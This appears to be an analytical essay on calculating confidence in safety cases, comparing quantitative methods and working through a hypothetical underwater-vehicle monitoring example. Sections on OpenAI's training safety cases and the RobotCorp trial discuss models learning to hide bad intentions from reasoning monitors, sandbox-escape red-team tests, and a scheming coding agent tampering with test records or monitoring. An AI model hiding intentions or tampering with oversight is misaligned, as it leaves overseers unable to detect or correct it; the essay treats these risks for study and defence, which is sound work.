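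Repeated runs of the panel varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* presents as a strength. This consistency shows that the method is repeatable, but it doesn't establish accuracy, because all 50 experts have the same training data and are likely to share blind spots, whatever roles they play. In the test on Metaculus questions, forecasts tended to be wrong more often when the experts disagreed, so agreement may be some evidence of accuracy, though the result was borderline (p = 0.053).

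In the full calculation for the seven-day shutdown claim, each of the three steps has its own sideclaim. All the figures are hypothetical:

| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the system offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

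The doubts in the three steps add up to 1.15, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of zero. Multiplying the confidences gives 21.8%. The paper's result is 17% because it also includes a sideclaim, with a confidence of 0.8, that the steps follow one another without delay. Bloomfield and Rushby omit this sideclaim when they discuss the example.

They argue that the 21.8% is exact because this is a cumulative case. The second subclaim concerns updating the safety case once someone has detected an attack, and the third concerns removing the system once its safety claim has become false. On this reading, 0.81 and 0.56 are already conditional probabilities, so multiplying them follows the chain rule.

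Whether this is right depends on which probability the assessor estimated. The chain rule requires the probability of a timely removal given that the first two steps succeeded on time, but the wording of the third subclaim does not limit it to those cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also notes that the same budget, staff and research may serve all three steps, so an organisation that has managed the first two is probably better than average at the third.

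Suppose the three figures are overall probabilities, but successful detection raises the chance of a timely update to 0.90, and success in both detection and update raises the chance of a timely removal to 0.80. The confidence is then $0.48 \times 0.90 \times 0.80$, or about 35%. The overall probabilities alone would allow any value from zero to 48%. To use the product as an exact result, an assessor should ask explicitly for conditional probabilities and record that the answers are conditional.

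The figures can still help a developer decide what to work on. In the paper's example, refuting a doubt about late detection would raise confidence in the branch from 17% to 25%. Refuting a doubt about whether managers would shut the system down would raise it only to 20%. This comparison treats the two doubts as independent, and the researchers leave dependent defeaters to future work. If pressure to keep the system running also discouraged staff from reporting attacks, the developer would have to consider both doubts together.

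### Graydon and Holloway's criticism

In work published in 2016 and 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. The methods' proponents had mostly illustrated them with examples, without controlled experiments or historical studies. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and got implausible results. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone relies on them in deciding whether to put a critical system into use.

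In one of their examples, nearly all of the many subclaims are strong but one is very weak, and methods that average the confidences still report high confidence in the parent. Another example shows that the result can depend on how the argument is divided. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without adding any information.

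A third example tests a method based on Bayesian networks. The argument is that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list is complete rises from 0.01% to 99.9%, confidence in safety rises only from 86.4% to 90.0%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 calculates confidence only after assessors have judged the argument logically sound. Assessors would reject a very weak subclaim or a hopelessly incomplete list at that stage. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the sideclaim, so 90% confidence in the other subclaims and 0.01% confidence in the list would give 0.009%. This answers the third example well.

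It only partly answers the first, because a subclaim can be weak without being obviously false. Suppose assessors accept nineteen subclaims at 99% and one at 70%. The equally weighted average is 97.6%, but the probability that all twenty are true is at most 70%. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their new rules are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They suggest also calculating the product of the confidences or the sum of the doubts to find such weak points. The product here is 58%, which would prompt someone to look for the cause.

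They call the example of a divided subclaim contrived and say that smaller parts would get lower confidence. That is true of a test campaign split into ten smaller ones, but not of a list of hazards, because a claim that covers one hazard is at least as likely to be true as a claim that covers that hazard and nine others. A better answer is to divide the weight along with the claim. If the first subclaim carried half the weight, each of its ten parts should carry a twentieth, and the average stays at 72.5%.

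None of this supplies the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for, because Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples with further examples. Practitioners are also sceptical of quantitative methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 had negative views and only one had a positive view.

Avoiding numbers has its own risks. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that differing interpretations of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion. Before the Challenger disaster, however, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby use numbers mainly to compare arguments and to decide how much effort a less critical system deserves.

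### Shared evidence in Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic

Six of the twelve methods that Graydon and Holloway examined use Dempster–Shafer theory or a similar theory of evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted, whereas ordinary probability divides all of it between "true" and "false". For example, a report might justify a belief of 0.8 that an assumption holds, with the other 0.2 uncommitted because the report contains no evidence against the assumption.

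Dempster's rule combines such beliefs from independent sources. If two sources each support the assumption with 0.8 and neither contradicts it, the combined belief is

$$1 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.96.$$

This uses the same arithmetic as the diversity rule and has the same weakness. If both sources draw on one report, the correct belief is still 0.8.

Subjective logic also separates a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim, and it has different rules for independent and dependent sources. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, proposed in May 2026 to use it for every link in a safety argument. Each claim gets a belief $b$, a disbelief $d$ and an uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. With $r$ observations for the claim and $s$ against it, the usual values are

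$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

For independent sources, cumulative fusion adds up the observations. For dependent sources, averaging fusion takes their average. Suppose each source reports 18 successful tests and no failures:

| Evidence | Successes counted | Belief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 18 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Two sources with separate tests, cumulative fusion | 36 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
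| Two sources with the same tests, averaging fusion | 18 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Two sources that share nine tests, each test counted once | 27 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Neither kind of fusion produces the last row. To get that row, an assessor would have to know which tests the sources share and count each shared test once. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that arguments often violate the independence assumption, for instance when several performance measures use the same dataset or AI model. They suggest representing the shared sources explicitly, but leave this to future work.

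Failures can also be dependent even when the evidence about them is separate. Herd and colleagues call two opinions independent if their sources of evidence do not overlap, which they distinguish from statistical independence. Two teams could test a sonar and its monitor on separate missions, and murky water could still disable both. Subjective logic uses a form of multiplication to combine claims that must all hold, and this has the same weakness here as multiplying ordinary probabilities.

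Bloomfield and Rushby think theories of this kind are reasonable for weighing evidence but unsuitable for the reasoning built on it, because they try to judge the logic, the objections and the strength of an argument all at once. The uncertainty value is still useful to a decision-maker. A belief of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.5 is a reason to run more tests, while a belief of 0.5 with a disbelief of 0.5 suggests that the claim may be false.

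### Layers of protection at OpenAI

AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases for systems with several protections. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

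According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines rest on alignment training, which aims to make the model act as its developers intend; containment, which restricts what it can reach; and monitoring, which detects misaligned actions and can pause a run automatically. The guidelines do not cover a model's later use inside or outside the company.

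Alignment training and monitoring could fail together if the automated graders that set the rewards saw the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts. Training could then teach the model to hide bad intentions instead of giving them up, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss them. OpenAI therefore recommends that the graders not see the reasoning.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection meant to reduce dependence on any single safeguard. If one fails, the others should prevent harm, limit it or raise an alert. During training, when alignment is less certain, OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on sandboxing, which confines the model to a restricted environment. At each stage, it judges whether the combined protections are sufficient.

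When layers back one another up, the diversity rule applies if they fail independently, and the containment rule applies if their weaknesses coincide. OpenAI reports a kind of test that could help tell these cases apart. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside the training environment, which has sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers. An attempt that must get past all three layers tests them jointly, so the results are evidence about whether they fail together, at least under the kinds of attack the models try. These tests do not cover how a monitor depends on the model it watches. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat.

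### The RobotCorp trial

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried out a safety case for a company that uses someone else's AI system. The fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write some of the robots' software. The safety case covers the risk that the agent is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues aims of its own. The researchers built on an existing safety case by Google DeepMind and analysed the decision by playing the roles of those involved.

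The researchers mainly wanted to know whether decision-makers understand a safety case well enough to rely on it. They concluded that the method could be applied and that it led to changes in the system and its safety argument. The trial used an invented company, so it provides no failure rates.

Two findings by Barrett and colleagues bear on joint failure. They found that an attack on the assurance infrastructure can be a path to harm. An agent that could tamper with test records or monitoring would be a common cause, because it could violate a safety assumption and also disable the means of detecting the violation. They also found that customers like RobotCorp would benefit from safety cases for the AI component they buy, but that frontier developers do not currently provide them. Without one, a customer has less evidence about which weaknesses the agent might share with the tools that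 check its code.

Barrett and colleagues also ask developers to list the simplifications in an argument and show that each is true enough for the decision. Independence is an obvious candidate for this list. As in Tammet and colleagues' comparison of rules, assuming independence affects the decision only if the required confidence falls between the results with and without that assumption. For testing and static analysis, that range is 0.95 to 0.995.

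## One case calculated under each method

The methods are hard to compare across separate examples, so this section applies them all to one invented case. An underwater vehicle's safety argument assumes that the sonar error stays within its limit and that the vehicle turns as its model predicts. Each assumption has its own monitor:

| Assumption | Violated on | Its monitor is in failure on |
|---|---|---|
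| Sonar error | 2% of missions | 5% of missions |
| Turning | 1% of missions | 10% of missions |

The claim is that a mission contains no missed violation, so a single miss of either kind makes it false. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the monitors' conditional miss rates, $P(F_1 \mid V_1)$ and $P(F_2 \mid V_2)$. The sum of doubts then gives

$$\text{doubt} \;\le\; 0.02\,m_1 + 0.01\,m_2.$$

The violation rates are the same throughout. The methods differ in the miss rates they allow an engineer to claim.

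### Dependence between the two assumptions

If all four events are independent, the miss rates are 5% and 10%. Each kind of missed violation then has probability $0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.001$, and the doubt is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^2 = 0.001999 \approx 0.002.$$

Suppose the engineers know nothing about how the two violations depend on each other, but the monitors still fail independently of the violations and of each other. Let $z$ be the probability that a mission contains both violations, which can range from 0 to 0.01. The monitors miss both with probability $z \times 0.05 \times 0.10$, so the doubt is $0.002 - 0.005z$, which lies between 0.00195 and 0.002. The upper end is only 0.000001 above the result for independence. If the monitors may also fail together, the lower end drops to 0.0015 and the upper end stays at 0.002.

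### Dependence between an assumption and its monitor

If the engineers know nothing about how each violation depends on its own monitor, both miss rates could be 100%, because each monitor fails more often than its assumption. The bound is

$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.03,$$

the same as with no monitors.

Almost all of this increase comes from allowing any dependence between each assumption and its monitor. If the sonar pair is still independent of the turning pair, the doubt is at most $1 - 0.98 \times 0.99 = 0.0298$. Also allowing dependence between the pairs adds the remaining 0.0002.

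Dependence between the two kinds of miss can add almost nothing to the probability that the claim is false, because either miss is enough to make it false and their probabilities already add up almost in full under independence. But each miss requires both a violation and a monitor failure. Assuming that these two events are independent divides the sonar risk by 20 and the turning risk by 10, and dependence between them can cancel both reductions.

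If an engineer can defend independence for only one monitor, the sonar is the better choice. Defending it for the sonar gives $0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011$, while defending it for the turning monitor gives $0.02 + 0.001 = 0.021$.

### A common cause in 10% of violations

Suppose that 10% of violations have a cause that also disables the monitor, and that the monitor fails at its usual rate in the other 90%. The miss rates become

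$$m_1 = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.145, \qquad m_2 = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.10 = 0.19,$$

and the doubt is $0.02 \times 0.145 + 0.01 \times 0.19 = 0.0048$.

The common cause more than doubles the doubt but barely changes how often each monitor fails overall. The sonar monitor fails in 5.2% of missions instead of 5%, and the turning monitor in 10.1% instead of 10%.

### Limits from 19 and 9 violations

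Suppose that tests instead limit the miss rates to 15% and 30%. The bound is then

$$0.02 \times 0.15 + 0.01 \times 0.30 = 0.006.$$

A monitor with miss rate $m$ catches $n$ violations in a row with probability $(1-m)^n$. For the two limits,

$$0.85^{19} = 0.046, \qquad 0.70^{9} = 0.040.$$

Both are below 5%, so 19 sonar violations and 9 turning violations without a miss are the minimum needed to support each limit at 95% confidence. Collecting them takes an average of $19/0.02 = 950$ missions for sonar and $9/0.01 = 900$ for turning. The same missions can supply both kinds, but collecting enough of both takes nearly 1,100 missions on average.

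Both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence, because the two 5% doubts add up to at most 10%. Joint confidence of 95% would require 23 and 11 violations.

The calculation depends on how the engineers collect the violations:

- The violations must be independent draws from those that occur in operation, as Srivastava requires for this formula. Nineteen readings from one dive through silt are closer to one violation than to nineteen.
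- Someone must establish whether each assumption was violated without relying on its monitor. Engineers who look for violations only where an alarm sounded will never find a miss.
- The monitor, its alarm threshold and the operating conditions must stay the same.
- The engineers must fix the limits and the number of violations before the test.

Luo and colleagues use a general inequality to estimate how many violations it takes to check a fixed alarm. For the 15% limit, the inequality would require 67 violations without a miss, while the exact calculation requires 19.

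Even good monitors may fail such a test. If the true miss rate is 5% for the sonar monitor and 10% for the turning monitor, the sonar monitor has a 38% chance of catching all 19 violations and the turning monitor has a 39% chance of catching all 9. The chance that both pass is 15%. Allowing each monitor one miss raises this chance to 32%, but the test then requires 30 violations for the sonar monitor and 14 for the turning monitor.

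### Counting missed violations directly

The engineers could also count missions with a missed violation of either kind. By the same formula, 498 missions without one limit the doubt to 0.006 at 95% confidence. The last two columns show the chance of a clean result if the true miss rates are 5% and 10%:

| Target doubt | Limits on the miss rates | Violations needed | Average missions for each | Missions for a direct count | Chance of success, separate limits | Chance of success, direct count |
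|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 15%, 30% | 19 and 9 | 950 and 900 | 498 | 15% | 37% |
| 0.004 | 10%, 20% | 29 and 14 | 1,450 and 1,400 | 748 | 5% | 22% |
| 0.002 | 5%, 10% | 59 and 29 | 2,950 and 2,900 | 1,497 | 0.2% | 5% |

Littlewood and Povyakalo suspect that estimating the dependence between two channels by testing is as hard as estimating the system's failure probability directly. In this case, setting a separate limit for each monitor is harder than estimating that probability directly.

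Much of the extra cost comes from treating the two sets of violations separately. If they are independent samples, the engineers can rule out every pair of miss rates for which

$$(1-m_1)^{19}(1-m_2)^{9} < 0.05.$$

Among the remaining pairs, the doubt is highest, at about 0.0031, when the miss rates are 8.6% and 13.4%. The same 28 violations therefore support a bound roughly half as large as the original, at 95% confidence instead of 90%. The 0.006 bound is still useful if the two sets may be related, for example because some missions contained violations from both.

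Miss rates have an advantage over a direct count if the vehicle moves to a new site. If violations are twice as common there but stay the same kind, the separate limits give a bound of 0.012, while the direct count gives none. Engineers can also collect violations faster by sending the vehicle into difficult water, if these violations resemble the ones it will meet in service.

### Monitors that may be perfect

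Now let 5% and 10% be the probabilities that each monitor is imperfect. Even if an imperfect monitor misses every violation, the bound is

$$0.02 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.002.$$

This matches the result for independence but requires a different argument, which has two conditions. First, each monitor needs an exact rule that detects every violation. If a correctly programmed sonar monitor would still miss 5% of violations, the bound rises by $0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001$, to 0.003. Second, the monitors must not share sensors or other mechanisms with the parts they check. If shared mechanisms cause 10% of violations and always disable the monitor, the bound is 0.0048, as in the common-cause calculation.

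The assessor's beliefs about each violation rate and its monitor's imperfection must also be independent. If only the four averages are available, the bound returns to 0.03, because the violation rate might be high exactly when the monitor is faulty. An assessor who is certain that the violation rates are at most 4% and 2%, twice their averages, can limit the doubt to

$$0.04 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.004$$

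whatever the dependence between these beliefs.

Alternatively, the assessor can add the doubts, as Littlewood and Povyakalo do. If each of the four figures is an upper limit held with 95% confidence, the assessor can be at least 80% confident that the doubt is no more than 0.002.

Both methods give 0.002 for a single mission, but their results differ over many missions. The chance of at least one missed violation in 1,000 missions is 86% with independent failures, but at most 15% with possibly perfect monitors.

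Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for a simple, thoroughly verified channel. If this probability is 0.01 for both monitors, the bound falls to 0.0003.

### The results compared

The last two columns compare each method with full independence, first as a difference in confidence and then as a ratio of doubts:

| Method | Inputs it needs | Doubt | Confidence | Assurance lost | Ratio of doubts |
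|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full independence | Four rates and independence of all four events | 0.0020 | 0.9980 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown dependence between the assumptions | Four rates and monitors that fail independently of violations | 0.0020 | 0.9980 | 0.000001 | 1.0005 |
| Possibly perfect monitors | Violation rates, probabilities of imperfection, exact rules, no shared mechanisms, independent beliefs | 0.0020 | 0.9980 | 0.000001 | 1.0005 |
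| Common cause | Four rates and the share of violations with a common cause | 0.0048 | 0.9952 | 0.0028 | 2.4 |
| Measured miss rates | Violation rates, plus 19 and 9 violations without a miss | 0.0060 | 0.9940 | 0.0040 | 3 |
| Unknown dependence throughout | Four rates | 0.0300 | 0.9700 | 0.0280 | 15 |
| No monitors | Two violation rates | 0.0300 | 0.9700 | 0.0280 | 15 |

In the largest loss, confidence falls from 99.8% to 97%, so the number of missed violations in 10,000 missions could be 300 instead of 20. This 15-fold increase shows the size of the loss more clearly than the difference of 2.8 percentage points in confidence.

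The table can help a project decide what evidence to collect, a use that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for probabilistic assessment. Nearly 1,100 missions could lower the bound from 0.03 to 0.006. Lowering it to 0.002 with separate limits would take about 3,000 missions, and the monitors would probably fail the test even if their true miss rates were 5% and 10%.

### When the ranking changes

The common-cause model gives a lower doubt than the measured limits only for some inputs. If a share $\beta$ of violations has a common cause, the doubt is about $0.002 + 0.028\beta$, which passes 0.006 when $\beta$ is about 14%. The table shows the effect of this and other changes:

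| Change | Independence | Common cause | Measured miss rates | Unknown dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.0020 | 0.0048 | 0.0060 | 0.030 |
| Common cause in 20% of violations | 0.0020 | 0.0076 | 0.0060 | 0.030 |
| 59 and 29 violations without a miss | 0.0020 | 0.0048 | 0.0020 | 0.030 |
| Violations ten times rarer | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.003 |
| Both monitors in failure on 0.2% of missions | 0.00006 | 0.0031 | 0.0060 | 0.004 |

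In the second row, the test results also cast doubt on the model. If a common cause were present in 20% of violations, the sonar monitor would miss 24% of violations, and a monitor with that miss rate would catch 19 consecutive violations only 0.5% of the time.

If violations were ten times rarer, every doubt would be ten times smaller and the ranking would not change. But collecting 19 violations would then take about 9,500 missions on average, and collecting 9 would take about 9,000.

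The bound for unknown dependence is lower than the one from measured miss rates when each monitor fails on less than 0.3% of missions, as in the last row. The engineers can use whichever bound is lower for each monitor.

A different claim can change which dependence matters. If the claim fails only when both violations are missed on the same mission, full independence gives a doubt of $0.001^2 = 0.000001$. Unknown dependence between the two assumptions, which barely raised the doubt before, now raises it fiftyfold, to $0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.00005$. Unknown dependence between each assumption and its own monitor gives $0.02 \times 0.01 = 0.0002$, and unknown dependence throughout gives 0.01.

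### Why confidences and p-values are not in the table

The table gives probabilities for a whole mission, averaged over the conditions the vehicle meets. The confidence from a calibrated monitor, like those Ruchkin and colleagues combine, applies to one moment, given the readings available then. If a monitor reports 99% confidence at each of 100 moments, the probability that the assumption holds throughout could be anything from 0 to 99%.

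A missed violation is also undefined until the engineers choose a confidence threshold for the alarm. Suppose a conservative monitor gives one confidence per mission and clears the mission if it is at least $c$. At most a fraction $1-c$ of the cleared missions then contain a violation. With $c = 0.9$, the bound on missed violations is 10% of missions, which does not help when the sonar assumption fails on only 2%. Guaranteeing the 0.003 measured for the sonar would require a threshold of 0.997.

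A fixed threshold on p-values gives an alarm whose miss rate can go in the table. A p-value itself is neither a miss rate nor the probability of a violation.

With conformal prediction, engineers can use the 19 and 9 violations to set the alarms instead of testing them. If each monitor clears only missions that look safer than all its recorded violations, and those violations are exchangeable with the next one, the average doubt is at most $0.02/20 + 0.01/10 = 0.002$. If the violations are also independent, the miss rates are below 15% and 30% with 95% confidence each, so the 0.006 bound still holds. This method avoids the 85% risk of failing the test but may cause more false alarms.

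Luo and colleagues prove that an alarm that uses only the ranking of scores must have a false-alarm rate of at least $1 - (T+1)\epsilon$ to guarantee a miss rate of $\epsilon$ based on $T$ violations. With nine turning violations and a target miss rate of 5%, the alarm would sound on at least half of the missions without a turning violation. In their experience, $1.5/\epsilon - 1$ violations are enough to keep false alarms low, which means 29 for the sonar at 5% and 14 for turning at 10%.
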